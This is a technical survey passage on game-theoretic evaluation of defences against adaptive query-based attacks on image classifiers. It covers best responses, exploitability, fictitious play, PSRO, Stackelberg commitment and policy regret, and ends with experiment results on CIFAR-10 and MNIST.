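Only a few of the infinitely many possible beliefs over seven cards can occur in this game, because each of the gambler's 16 information sets leads to exactly one belief. Eight of these sets occur at the opening and eight after a pass and a bet. The team treated the reachable beliefs as the states of a finite MDP and solved it exactly by value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values converge.

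When tested against opponents that played an equilibrium strategy, the method's best responses earned exactly the value of the game, 0.0625 coins per hand for the dealer and −0.0625 for the gambler. No policy can earn more against an equilibrium opponent, so this result is a check that the reduction works. The experiment did not measure how much the method would win from weak players, although winning more from them is the main reason to compute a best response.

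A best response to an equilibrium strategy can itself be exploitable. With some cards, betting and passing earned the same against this opponent, and the team's policy chose between them with equal probability. The equilibrium policy used different probabilities, and another opponent might be able to profit from the difference.

The printed formula for the reward between two beliefs has an error that anyone rebuilding the method would need to correct. It multiplies the probability of the old state by that of the new one, as if the two were independent, but the dealer's card stays the same. With seven equally likely cards, the formula gives a possible transition a weight of 1/49 instead of 1/7. Averaging r(x, a) over the current belief avoids the problem. The team's results match the value of the game, so their program probably used the right weights.

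### Why exact solutions fail at scale

Most games have far more reachable beliefs, and a general method has to find the best action for every possible belief. At any finite horizon, the value function is made of flat pieces. In the session game, for example, the cost at the second query after a truthful first answer is the lower of the two straight lines 4b and 1 − b. But going back one step can turn n pieces into as many as A × nᴼ, where A is the number of actions and O the number of observations. With two of each, 2 pieces can become 8, then 128, then 32,768. Solvers discard pieces that are never best, but the worst case remains intractable.

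In an attack on an image classifier, even one belief may be too large to store. The state hidden from the attacker includes the filter's memory. A queue of a hundred small colour photographs contains 307,200 pixel values, and a belief assigns probabilities to all the possible queues. To apply Bayes' rule to an incoming image, the defender needs to know how likely an attacker and an ordinary customer would each be to send it at that point. If the attacker's policy uses its past queries and the labels it received, the hidden state also grows throughout a session of up to 5,000 queries.

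Exact best responses can still be computed in very large games if the opponent's full policy is available and the game has a helpful structure. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, computed them for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ game states. The usual method visits every state in the game tree once. At each end point, it weights the payoff by the probability that chance and the opponent's policy would lead there. These weights form a belief that has not yet been scaled to add up to 1. On the way back up the tree, the method chooses the best action at each of the player's information sets. At three billion states per second, this method would take about ten years.

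The team made the calculation faster in four ways:

- They walked through the tree of public events, meaning the bets and the face-up cards, and handled all of a player's possible hands together. The opponent cannot see which hand the player holds, so the probabilities of the opponent's hands can be reused for each one. The team estimated that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.
- They sorted the hands by strength at the end of each game, which avoided comparing every pair. This was 7.7 times faster than direct comparison.
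- They treated situations that differ only in the names of the suits as one, which made the public tree 21.5 times smaller.
- They split the work into 24,570 independent parts. These took 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors.

The results showed that ordinary matches reveal little about a policy's weaknesses. The team measured losses per game in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets. A player who folds every hand loses 750, and a strong professional aims to win at least 50. Of the programs tested from a 2010 competition, the top-ranked one lost 300 to its best response. PULPO, another program, lost only 9 in matches against that top-ranked program but 399 to its own best response. Similarly, a filter's survival against several known attacks is weak evidence of how it would fare against the strongest one.

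Simplifying the game can also mislead. Many of the poker programs came from solving a smaller game that treated similar hands as identical. As the solver ran longer, the policy kept improving in the smaller game, but in the full game it improved quickly and then slowly got worse. A defence that reduces each image to a short list of features also relies on a simplified game, so improvements there may not carry over to the full game.

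The same acceleration would probably help less with query attacks. In poker, up to 1,326 private hands share each sequence of public events, so many calculations can be reused. In an image attack, most of the variety comes from the images, and two sessions rarely contain the same sequence of images.

### Learning from samples

Reinforcement learning avoids calculating the belief by playing many sessions against the fixed opponent. The learner does not need an explicit description of the opponent's policy, because each session samples the opponent's behaviour. It replaces the exact belief with a record of the past, a neural network's memory or a list of features. The extent to which the best-response guarantee still holds depends on what the learner keeps from each session and how it searches for a policy.

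In *On-line Learning in Tree MDPs by Treating Policies as Bandit Arms*, Shah, Anandanarayanan and colleagues (2026) keep the full history. In a tree MDP, only one sequence of states and actions leads to each state. A game with perfect recall against a fixed opponent becomes a tree MDP if each history of the player's actions and observations is treated as a separate state. The learner has to estimate the transition probabilities, which include the opponent's policy, from complete episodes.

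Testing every policy separately would be hopeless, because their number grows exponentially with the number of states. Shah and colleagues instead let policies share data. Call a policy consistent with an end point if it chooses all of the player's actions on the path there. The policy's value is then

V(π) = Σ q(σ) ρ(σ),

where the sum runs over the end points σ consistent with π, ρ(σ) is the total reward on the way to σ, and q(σ) is the probability that the opponent and chance make the moves that lead there. To estimate q(σ), the learner divides the number of episodes that reached σ by the number played with any policy consistent with it. One episode therefore provides evidence about many policies, including some that the learner has never tried.

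The method also measures its own uncertainty. Suppose total rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the least-tested end point of a policy has m consistent episodes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's true value is below the estimate plus

√( (8 / 3m) ln(1/δ) ),

and a similar bound holds on the other side. For a margin of 0.05 with δ = 0.05, m has to be about 3,200. One of the team's algorithms uses such bounds to decide when to stop, and returns a policy within a chosen distance ε of the best response with probability at least 1 − δ. This is weaker than an exact solution, but it is still a guarantee.

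In experiments on three games, the algorithms consistently did better than the available alternatives. The largest game, a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves, has millions of states. The ten-query session game is similar in size, with 699,050 defender records, but each additional query multiplies the number of records by about four. A method that treats every history separately therefore cannot handle a session with thousands of queries.

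The method also assumes that the learner knows the reward for every transition. This is reasonable in poker, where the rules specify who wins the pot. In the session game, the reward for an answer depends on whether the sender was an attacker, which the defender's record does not include. An evaluator could reveal the sender's type at the end of each simulated session and make it part of the end point, but a deployed defence would often have no such label.

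Ružejnikov and Guy (2026), in *Robust sequential decision-making in adversarial environments*, learn a model of the opponent and then plan with it. Their player counts how often the adversary has taken each action in each state and adds a small starting count for every action. With two actions and starting counts of 1, an adversary who has chosen "close" eight times and "spread" twice gets an estimated probability of 9/12 = 0.75 for "close". The planner solves the Bellman equation as if these estimates were exact and updates them as play continues. In the Coin Game, a test with two competing agents, this method clearly outperformed Q-learning, which learns action values directly without planning. It kept an advantage when it also had to learn the transition probabilities.

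Planning with the average estimate ignores how uncertain that estimate is, so the planner assigns no value to finding out what the adversary does. A full treatment would include the adversary's policy in the hidden state and keep a probability distribution over the possible policies throughout planning. The method also requires the player to see the adversary's action after each step, but Ružejnikov and Guy acknowledge that these actions are hidden in many security problems. Their proof of convergence covers only adversaries with a fixed policy.

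Their Bellman equation has a further problem. It values future states as if the player could see the adversary's action before choosing, although both sides are supposed to choose at the same time. The maximum over the player's actions is inside the average over the adversary's actions, when it should be outside. In matching pennies against an opponent who chooses at random, every policy has a value of 0, but with γ = 0.9 their equation gives 10, as though the player won every round. A planner that used it would choose this game over a sure gain of 0.5 a round, which has a value of 5. The good results in the Coin Game show that the error need not ruin performance, but the equation does not in general produce a best response.

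Tsingenopoulos and colleagues use a feature-based learner for query attacks. They describe this as treating the Adversarial Markov Game as a belief-state MDP while "relaxing the requirement of knowing the exact opponent policies". In practice, each player feeds its features to a neural network instead of calculating a belief. The network is trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much the policy changes in each update. The players can therefore train on real images without a formula for how the opponent behaves.

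They say that the resulting policies will also be best responses in the full game, but this follows from the reduction only if three further conditions hold. The features must preserve everything in the player's history that matters for its decisions, training must find the best policy rather than a local optimum, and the opponent must stay fixed throughout. They freeze the opponent in most of their experiments and acknowledge that the theoretical guarantees of convergence no longer hold when both sides learn at once. The method does not check whether the first two conditions are met.

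In the two-query session, a defence that sees only whether the current query looks similar cannot get its expected cost below 0.18, however long it trains. If it also sees the earlier signal and its own earlier answer, it can reach the optimum of 0.175, though training may still fail to find the optimal policy. The difference is small here, but in a large game nobody knows the exact optimum, so an evaluator cannot tell how far a learned policy's expected cost is above it.

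Before relying on a training program, an evaluator can run it on a small game with a known solution, such as the two-query session. If the defender's cost settles well above 0.175, the features, the rewards or the training are probably at fault. Reaching 0.175 is necessary, but it does not guarantee that the same program will find a best response in a game with thousands of queries.

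## When both sides adapt: from best responses to equilibria

In the two-query session game, the best defence against "close" gives the defender a loss of 0.175, but this rises to 1.715 if the attacker switches to "spread". We call this defence "selective" because it misdirects only in sessions where at least one query looks similar to earlier ones. A cruder "blanket" defence ignores the signals and misdirects exactly one query in every session. No attack can succeed against it, and the defender's loss averages 0.5, all of it from misleading one query in each benign session.

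No defence can guarantee an expected loss below 0.5. Against "spread", which looks just like benign traffic, the defender's belief stays at 0.5 throughout. Two truthful answers then give an expected loss of 0.5 × 4 = 2, and any false answer gives at least 0.5. The blanket defence guarantees an expected loss of at most 0.5, so 0.5 is the value of the game, and "spread" and the blanket defence form an equilibrium.

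| Attacker's policy | Cost with the selective defence | Cost with the blanket defence |
|---|---|---|
| Always "close" | 0.175 | 0.5 |
| Always "spread" | 1.715 | 0.5 |

These costs include the harm to benign users. We can still treat the game as zero-sum, because the attacker's actions in its own sessions don't affect that harm.

### Why taking turns to adapt can go in circles

An obvious way to look for an equilibrium is for the players to take turns computing best responses. Suppose the attacker starts with "close". The defender replies with the selective defence, the attacker switches to "spread", and the defender moves to the blanket defence. Every attack now fails, so the attacker is indifferent between its policies. If it stays with "spread", the process has reached the equilibrium, but if it switches back to "close", the selective defence becomes the best response again and the sequence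 repeats.

The cost therefore takes the values 0.175, 1.715, 0.5 and 0.5 before it returns to 0.175. An evaluator who stopped just after the defender's first update would report 0.175, although the attacker's next update would raise the cost almost tenfold.

In matching pennies, best responses cycle even without ties. The player who wants the coins to match copies the opponent's heads, the opponent switches to tails, and the first player follows. The cycle never ends because one player can always gain by switching.

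Letting both sides learn at the same time doesn't solve the problem. A learning opponent changes the transition probabilities while the other player is still estimating them, so the reduction to a POMDP no longer applies. Small steps do not help either, as matching pennies shows. Let x be twice the matching player's probability of heads, minus 1, and define y in the same way for the opponent. The matching player's expected gain is xy, and both x and y are zero at the equilibrium. If both players follow their gradients with step size η, the update is

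x′ = x + ηy, y′ = y − ηx,

so x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²). Each step takes the players further from the equilibrium. With η = 0.1, a pair that starts at a distance of 0.1 is about 0.16 away after 100 steps.

A small pull towards equal chances, called regularisation, reverses this. If each player also moves 1% of the way back to zero at every step, the squared distance is multiplied by 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901 each time, and after 100 steps the pair is about 0.06 away. In a game whose equilibrium is not at equal chances, the pull also shifts the point where learning settles, so it has to be weak or fade over time.

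### Exploitability

A cycle can pass through policies that look excellent against the current opponent, so an evaluator needs a measure that does not depend on that opponent. Exploitability measures how much a best-responding opponent gains against a policy beyond the value of the game. The selective defence has an exploitability of 1.715 − 0.5 = 1.215, and the blanket defence has none. The attacker's policy of always playing "close" has an exploitability of 0.5 − 0.175 = 0.325.

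Research papers often give one number for a pair of policies. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, use the average of the two players' figures,

½ [ max over π₁′ of J(π₁′, π₂) − min over π₂′ of J(π₁, π₂′) ],

where J is the first player's expected payoff. For "close" and the selective defence, this gives (1.715 − 0.175)/2 = 0.77. The value of the game cancels out, which is convenient when nobody knows it. But the average mixes the weakness of the defence with the weakness of the attack it trained against, so an evaluator of the defence should also report the cost under the best attack found.

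Finding that attack exactly is infeasible in large games, so *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) trains a learner to approximate it by playing against the policy under test, which is held fixed. At each decision, the learner samples possible hidden states from the exact belief that the fixed policy implies and searches ahead from them. A neural network estimates the value of positions beyond the search. The learner's winnings are a lower bound on what a perfect opponent would win.

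The bound can be tight. In tests on rough approximations to an equilibrium in seven small games, the method found between 94.9% and 99.9% of their exploitability, which could be calculated exactly.

It can also be very loose, as the team's experiments with the board game Go show. They tested two versions of AlphaZero that differed in how the value network learned. One version won about 77% of its games against the other but lost about 40% to its trained opponent, while the other lost only about 20% to its own. The version that was stronger head-to-head therefore seemed weaker in the worst case. The team then trained the opponent in stages, starting against an AlphaZero that used only one simulation and working up to the full 800, and the estimate rose to around 90%. The earlier figures had mostly measured how hard the flaws were to find, so the ranking of the two versions is less certain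 too.

Domain knowledge can matter as much as training. Against a reconstruction of the poker program Slumbot, the learned opponent won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand. An older, poker-specific search, which its designers restricted to checking or calling in the first two betting rounds, had won 4,020 against the original program. An evaluator who has several attacks should therefore report the strongest result and include attacks designed specifically for the defence being tested.

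The method of Timbers and colleagues requires access to the frozen policy and a belief small enough to store. An evaluator usually has access to the defence, but a belief over the contents of an image queue is far too large to store. Ordinary reinforcement learning still gives a valid lower bound, though it may be weaker.

### Fictitious play and policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play is the same as plain alternation, except that each player responds to the average of all the opponent's past policies rather than to the latest one. "Average" here means picking one past policy at random before a session and using it until the session ends.

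In the session game, the first round again produces "close" and the selective defence. In the second round, the attacker replies with "spread". The attacker's average now plays each policy half the time, and the defender's best response to it is the blanket defence. From then on, the selective defence keeps a small share of the defender's average, so "spread" always does strictly better than "close" and the tie that caused the cycle never arises. After t rounds, the defender's average uses the selective defence with probability 1/t and has an exploitability of 1.215/t, which is 0.12 after ten rounds and 0.012 after a hundred.

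The guarantee applies to the average, so an operator who deployed only the latest policy would generally lose it. Drawing a policy at the start of each session also requires knowing when sessions start, and a service that cannot link queries to senders doesn't know this. A single policy that randomises at each move would remove the need for this draw, but someone would have to compute or train it.

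The double oracle method chooses the mixture more carefully. It keeps a list of policies for each side, computes the expected payoff of every pairing, and solves the resulting table as a small one-shot game. Each side then computes a best response to the opponent's mixture in that solution and adds it to its list. The process stops when neither side can find an improvement. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) follow the same procedure but use reinforcement learning to compute the best responses.

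A double oracle solving the session game would stop at the table of costs above. At equilibrium, the defender always uses the blanket defence, while the attacker can play "close" in up to 79% of its sessions. At that share, the selective defence has an expected cost of 0.175 × 0.79 + 1.715 × 0.21, or about 0.5, which matches the blanket defence. Above it, the selective defence would have the lower expected cost. An attacker can therefore be at equilibrium while most of its sessions look easy to detect.

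In finite two-player zero-sum games, fictitious play and the double oracle converge to an equilibrium if every best response is exact. However, each round can require solving a reinforcement learning problem, and both methods may need many rounds. When the best responses are learned, the process may also stop because training failed to find an improvement that exists.

### Do the specialised methods earn their cost?

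Researchers have long believed that ordinary policy-gradient methods such as PPO fail in games with hidden information because of the cycling described above. Rudolph and colleagues tested this belief on three generic methods and four specialised ones. The generic methods were PPO, a variant called PPG, and magnetic mirror descent (MMD). MMD picks the next policy π to maximise

E[q(A)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ),

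where q(A) is the estimated value of an action, πₜ is the current policy, ρ is a fixed reference policy, and KL measures how far apart two distributions are. The middle term is the regularising pull, and the last one limits the size of the update. PPO has looser versions of both, since practitioners usually add a bonus for randomness to its objective.

Three of the four specialised methods adapt procedures with known guarantees: NFSP adapts fictitious play, PSRO adapts the double oracle, and ESCHER adapts counterfactual regret minimisation. Counterfactual regret minimisation tracks how much better each action at an information set would have done than the current strategy, and shifts probability towards the better actions. The fourth method, R-NaD, is a policy-gradient method built around regularisation.

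The team used five games with between 6 and 27 million information sets: a version of Liar's Dice, and four versions of tic-tac-toe or three-by-three Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. They wrote software that calculates exact exploitability in these games in about 30 to 90 seconds. For each game and method, they tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, then reran the best five settings with ten new seeds each. This came to 5,250 tuning runs and 1,750 evaluation runs, each of 10 million steps.

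None of the specialised methods outperformed the generic ones. NFSP and R-NaD matched or came close to them in some cases, PSRO did well only sporadically in one version of Hex, and ESCHER was never competitive. In direct play, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1, PPO averaged between 0.09 and 0.28 against NFSP across the five games, and between 0.28 and 0.49 against PSRO. A score of 0.49 in Liar's Dice means winning about three games in four. The three generic methods performed roughly equally.

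Rudolph and colleagues leave the question open. Four of the five games are alike, and the study covers only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, which have dozens of successors. They also tuned the methods they expected to lose, although they published all their runs. In preliminary experiments, every method kept improving beyond 10 million steps, so longer training might change the ranking.

The results make PPO a reasonable choice for training an attacker and a defence, as Tsingenopoulos and colleagues do, with two reservations. The generic methods in the study used a larger bonus for randomness than is typical in single-player problems, so default settings may not work as well. More seriously, the team that tested them chose settings by exact exploitability, which nobody can calculate for an attack on an image classifier. An evaluator would have to choose settings by training new attacks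 against each candidate defence, and the Go experiments showed how loose that estimate of exploitability can be.

### Reductions that leave both players free

The belief-state reduction fails when the opponent is free to choose its policy, because the value of a position then depends on the policy that led to it. Suppose neither query in a session looked similar and the first answer was truthful. If the attacker plays "close", the defender's belief in an attack is 0.047 and a second truthful answer gives a loss of 0.188. If the attacker plays "spread", the belief is 0.5 and the same answer gives a loss of 2. Backward induction therefore cannot assign a loss to this position without knowing the attacker's earlier policy.

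Public-belief methods solve this by making the policies part of the game. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with a card game in which each of two players holds one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In the modified version, only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, the player announces the probability of taking each action with each possible card, and the referee draws an action using the probabilities for the player's actual card. Everyone can then update the same beliefs about the cards by Bayes' rule. The new state consists of the public moves and 104 probabilities, one for each card and player, and a move consists of 156 probabilities, one for each card and action. Nothing in this state is hidden, so methods for games like chess apply in principle.

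The team's program, ReBeL, combines such states with self-play and search. It provably converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, and it beat a top professional at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. The construction assumes that the rules and the players' policies are common knowledge, but the paper gives a way to drop the assumption about policies when ReBeL plays a real opponent.

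Announcing a policy can also change the game. In rock-paper-scissors with doubled stakes whenever someone plays scissors, the only equilibrium is to play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Once one player has announced this policy, every reply earns zero, so the other player loses nothing in the public game by always playing scissors. But in the original game, that policy would lose 2 every round to an opponent who always played rock. *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* proves that an equilibrium of the public game can translate into a policy that is as exploitable as possible. The attacker in the session game was likewise free to choose any reply once it faced the blanket defence.

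The paper's remedy is again regularisation, which makes the best reply unique. If the reference policy gives every action a probability of at least ε, the regularised equilibrium has an exploitability of at most

αT |log ε|

in the original game, where α is the strength of the pull and T the number of steps. In an experiment on the modified rock-paper-scissors, a solver without regularisation found an equilibrium of the public game but stayed highly exploitable in the original. When the team faded the regularisation out gradually, exploitability fell to zero in both.

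The bound becomes weak in long games. With two actions, a uniform reference and α = 0.01, it is 0.14 for 20 steps. For 10,000 decisions it is 69, which is too large to be useful if a successful attack causes a loss of 4. Reducing it to 0.14 again would require an α of about 0.00002, and learning with so little regularisation may be slow or unstable.

Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026), in *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs*, solve zero-sum POSGs without announcements. A central planner keeps a joint distribution over the hidden state and both players' histories. At each stage, it chooses a decision rule for one player and then for the other, but the players still act simultaneously. Splitting the choice replaces one exponentially large optimisation with smaller linear programs, whose size is polynomial in the number of histories and stored value pieces. The equilibrium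 and its value carry over exactly to the original game.

On a ten-step version of Adversarial Tiger, a standard small test problem, the method took 287 seconds to reach an exploitability of 0.02. The previous method, which optimises both players' rules together, took 7,648 seconds to reach 0.05. The new method is not always faster. On a three-step recycling problem, it took 27 seconds and the old one took 5. In the longest game reported, which had 14 steps, exploitability was still 0.18 after half an hour. An attack with 5,000 queries is far longer than any of these games.

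Escudie and colleagues object that public-belief reductions change who knows what and can produce highly exploitable strategies. The objection is sound for the unregularised version, and regularisation does not recover an exact equilibrium. But a defence with a small proven exploitability would be good enough for most operators.

These methods rely on announced policies and on a planner that sees both the attacker's target image and the filter's memory, and a real attacker and defender have neither. This matters less when an evaluator simulates both sides, because the announcements and the joint distribution are only bookkeeping inside the solver, and the resulting defence can run on its own. The harder requirements are a zero-sum game, a known model of that game, and few enough private histories to list. A toy game like the two-query session meets them, but a classifier that receives photographs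 does not.

### Committing to a defence first

An equilibrium treats the two sides alike, but an operator installs a filter first and attackers then probe it. In a Stackelberg game, which models this order, the leader commits to a policy, and the other player sees it and chooses a best response. If the policy is random, the leader can keep the outcome of each random choice secret. In matching pennies, a leader who commits to equal chances breaks even on average if the opponent knows only the chances, but loses every round if the opponent sees the coin before choosing.

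In two-player zero-sum games, the leader can guarantee exactly its equilibrium payoff, so the best commitment in the session game is the blanket defence, with its loss of 0.5. Commitment can matter in other games. In Kroer's missile crisis, if the Soviet Union could commit to war, it would deter the United States from responding and get a payoff of 2 instead of 1.

McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, formulate defence in this way. (Jeremy McMahan, the lead author, is not the McMahan who wrote the 2006 thesis on planning.) Their victim is a program that acts in some environment, such as a robot finding its way across a floor. At each step, the attacker can tamper with the state of the environment, with what the victim observes, with the victim's action or with its reward. A set of allowed manipulations keeps the attack from being obvious.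 If the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an MDP whose size is polynomial in the size of the environment and the policy. The victim's problem is

max over π of min over ν in BR(π) of V₁(π, ν),

where π is the victim's policy, BR(π) is the set of the attacker's best responses, and V₁ is the victim's expected reward. The minimum covers ties, which the victim assumes will go against it. Since the attacker and the victim intervene one after another and the victim may see only a falsified observation, the whole contest is a partially observable turn-based game, which is in essence a TT-POMG.

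If the attacker can falsify observations, even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard to compute, so no known efficient method works in every case. This holds for any fixed margin of error, even if both sides may use only policies that ignore the past. The difficulty arises even against one fixed attack, because a victim whose observations are falsified already has to solve a POMDP.

The problem becomes tractable when the victim sees the true state and the attacker cannot falsify it. McMahan and colleagues solve it in polynomial time for games with a fixed horizon and finitely many possible rewards, whatever the attacker's goals. The attacker sees the victim's action before tampering with it, so the victim gains nothing by randomising. Backward induction can therefore find the victim's best action at each state by computing the attacker's reply to each possible action.

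An example of this is a ten-by-ten grid with lava pits and two unguarded regions where attacks are possible. The ordinary optimal route scores 3 without an attack, but −160 under an attack on actions and −100 under an attack on observations. The defended route passes between the two regions and still scores 3.

A game with a query filter belongs to the NP-hard class. The filter's operator sees images that the attacker has chosen but never sees whether a sender is an attacker, so the game is not fully observable. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and some games, such as the two-query session, are still easy to solve. But an evaluator cannot expect a general solver to find the optimal commitment for a realistic filter, and will usually have to compare a few candidate defences by training an attack against each.

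### Policy regret: a defence that keeps learning

Some operators prefer a defence that learns while deployed to one fixed in advance. Online learning is usually measured by regret, the difference between the learner's result and what the best fixed policy would have achieved in hindsight. Ordinary regret assumes that the opponent would have behaved the same way whatever the learner did, which is false for an adaptive attacker.

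Suppose an attacker in the session game always plays a best response to the installed defence, and chooses "close" when it is indifferent. Over 1,000 sessions, an operator who uses the blanket defence faces "close" attacks and can expect a cost of 500. With the selective defence, the attacker would play "spread" and the expected cost would be 1,715. Ordinary regret still makes the blanket defence look like a bad choice, because it compares both defences against the same "close" attacks. The selective defence would have a cost of 175 against those attacks, so the regret is 325.

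Policy regret makes the right comparison. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, defines it over T episodes as

PR(T) = max over π* of Σ [ V(π*, R(π*)) − V(πₜ, gₜ) ],

where πₜ and gₜ are the learner's and adversary's policies in episode t, V is the learner's expected reward, and R(π*) is how the adversary would have settled down against a learner who always played π*. In the example, the blanket defence has a policy regret of zero.

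Arora presents an algorithm whose policy regret over T episodes grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the game. The average regret per episode therefore shrinks as 1/√T, so reducing it tenfold takes about a hundred times as many episodes. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can beat this rate in general, even against an adversary who never adapts.

The algorithm rarely changes its policy, because the adversary needs time to settle after each change. It picks the policy that looks best under the most favourable model consistent with the data so far. It discards the data from the first few episodes, then keeps the policy for a stretch whose maximum length doubles each time. If the new data contradict the model, it ends the stretch early. Without this check, a single bad choice could persist for a large share of the episodes.

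The assumptions are demanding for a security setting:

- The adversary's response depends only on the learner's last m policies, or on older ones with rapidly fading weight. With unlimited memory, low policy regret is impossible in general, since an adversary could punish one early mistake for ever.
- The response changes smoothly with the learner's policy. The attacker in the example violates this, because a defence that was selective in just 1% of sessions would make it switch completely from "close" to "spread". An attacker who retrains gradually might satisfy it.
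- Short runs of the learner's observations reveal differences between possible models of the environment. Spread queries that look exactly like benign traffic are meant to prevent this.
- The learner's reward depends on what it observes. A filter often never finds out whether it has stopped an attack or misled a customer.

The constants also grow with the number of possible observations on both sides, so the bound is not useful in practice for raw images. It is more relevant to a service that reduces each session to a few signals and later confirms which senders were attackers.

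### Which solution concept fits which claim

Each of these concepts supports a different claim about a defence, and the session game has a number for each.

| Claim | What the evaluator needs | In the session game |
|---|---|---|
| No defence does better against this one attack, which will not change | The defender's best response | 0.175 against "close" |
| An attacker who studies this defence can do at least this much damage | A trained attack on the frozen defence | 1.715 for the selective defence, if training finds "spread" |
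| No attacker in the model can do more damage than this | An exact best response or a proven upper bound | 0.5 for the blanket defence |
| No other defence has a better guarantee | An equilibrium of a zero-sum game | 0.5, the value of the game |
| This is the best defence to install before an attacker with its own goals responds | A Stackelberg solution | 0.5, because the game is zero-sum |
| Over many sessions, a learning defence does about as well as the best fixed one | A bound on policy regret | 0 for the blanket defence, which needs no learning |

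If the attacker's gains do not equal the defender's losses, an equilibrium gives no guarantee against a different attacker. An operator who wants that guarantee has to solve the more cautious zero-sum version of the game. Exact best responses are impractical to compute for an image classifier that answers thousands of queries, so a trained attack usually gives only a lower bound on the damage an optimal attacker could do.

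## Testing a defence against an adaptive attacker: experiments on image classifiers

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tested their game on image classifiers by training attacks and defences against each other in turn. At most steps they froze one side's best policy, trained the other side against it, and measured how close the attack came to a usable adversarial example. A defence's score depended heavily on whether the attacker had been able to adapt to it.

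### The protocol

The experiments use two datasets, the colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. For each dataset, the team trained one classifier normally and another of the same design with adversarial training. The second classifier trained for ten passes on ordinary images, then for ten more on batches that also contained adversarial examples.

The attacks are targeted versions of HopSkipJump and BAGS. The team recorded the remaining distance after 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 queries, with benign queries making up half the traffic. All results come from the same 100 held-out episodes, which start at an average distance of 20.01 on CIFAR-10 and 10.62 on MNIST. A perfect defence would keep the attacker near those distances.

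An attack succeeds if its best candidate ends within a distance of 3 from the original. This threshold is generous on CIFAR-10, where HopSkipJump reaches an average distance of 0.42 when there is no active defence. It is much tighter on MNIST, where the same attack only reaches 2.61, so a slightly different threshold could change the MNIST success rates a lot.

The main scenarios build on one another:

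1. The standard attack, with its published settings, faces no active defence.
2. The standard attack faces a fixed defence, whose detection threshold the team set by hand.
3. An adaptive attack trains against the fixed defence.
4. An adaptive defence trains against the standard attack.
5. The team freezes the defence from step 4 and trains a new attack against it.
6. The team freezes the best attack from step 5 and trains a new defence against it.
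7. Both sides learn at the same time. The team reports this scenario twice, once with the best outcome for the attacker and once with the best for the defender.

All the learning agents use PPO. For each scenario, the team tried up to 30 combinations of training settings and rewards. Training runs lasted between 20,000 and 400,000 steps, whereas in the study by Rudolph and colleagues, PPO was still improving after 10 million steps on much smaller games. The comparison is rough, because one step of the HopSkipJump attacker covers a whole batch of queries. Still, an attack may have failed only because its training run was too short.

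### What the agents observe

The BAGS attacker bases its decisions on eight numbers: the number of queries so far, the share of queries that returned the wanted label, the starting distance, the current distance, the ratio of the two distances, the change in that ratio compared with its recent average, the frequency of improvements, and their average size. The HopSkipJump attacker gets a similar list.

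These features track the attack's progress but carry little information about the defence. An exact belief state would assign a probability to every possible condition of the defence: whether it is running, which queries it has stored, and which of its answers were false. Suppose two attackers each failed on ten of their last twenty queries. One failed only on queries that closely resembled earlier ones, while the other failed at random. Only the first has good evidence of a similarity filter, yet all eight features could have the same values for both attackers.

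The defender's features are 64 numbers produced by a neural network. The network's input is the set of differences between the new query and each of the 25 most recently flagged queries. The team trained the network on benign queries and queries from HopSkipJump. Each training example had three parts, two from one source and one from the other, and training moved the network's outputs for the matching pair closer together and its output for the third part further away.

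The team turned to learned features after the defence failed to learn an effective policy against HopSkipJump from hand-designed ones. The hand-designed features were distances, geometric properties of the attack and the classifier's internal activations, which the team tried alone and in combination. The learned features also worked well against BAGS.

The 64 numbers are not a belief state either, because they omit relevant evidence. They contain nothing about queries that the defence let through, including the early queries of an attack whose start it missed. They also exclude each flagged query once 25 newer ones have arrived, and they don't reflect how common attacks have been lately, which a belief would take into account. The policies are small networks without memory, so they cannot recover the missing information.

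The best-response guarantee from the belief-state reduction therefore does not apply to these agents. A successful attack is still valid evidence of a weakness, whatever features it used, but failure is weaker evidence that the defence is strong, because a better-informed attacker might have succeeded.

### HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10

On the normally trained CIFAR-10 model, HopSkipJump succeeded in every test episode without an active defence. The fixed defence cut its success rate to 7%, but an attack trained against that defence succeeded 85% of the time, so most of the protection had depended on the attacker not adapting.

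The adaptive defence did better, reducing the standard attack's success rate to 0%. A new attack trained against it reached only 2%, and retraining the defence brought the rate back to 0%.

The table combines these success rates with mean distances after 5,000 queries. The distances come from the earlier version of the paper, *Adversarial Markov Games*, which covers the same scenarios. The two versions can differ slightly; for example, one MNIST distance is 3.40 in the earlier version and 3.41 in the later one. All figures in the table are for normally trained models.

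| Scenario | HopSkipJump success, CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump distance, CIFAR-10 | BAGS distance, CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump distance, MNIST | BAGS distance, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack, no active defence | 100% | 0.42 | 7.22 | 2.61 | 5.24 |
| Standard attack, fixed defence | 7% | 9.21 | 15.17 | 5.73 | 7.94 |
| Adaptive attack, fixed defence | 85% | 2.12 | 2.00 | 2.74 | 3.19 |
| Standard attack, adaptive defence | 0% | 15.37 | 20.00 | 9.87 | 10.45 |
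| New attack, same defence frozen | 2% | 10.69 | 1.18 | 2.80 | 3.10 |
| Same attack frozen, new defence | 0% | 15.69 | 16.07 | 9.99 | 9.76 |
| Both learning, attacker's best case | 23% | 7.64 | 5.73 | 6.76 | 4.92 |
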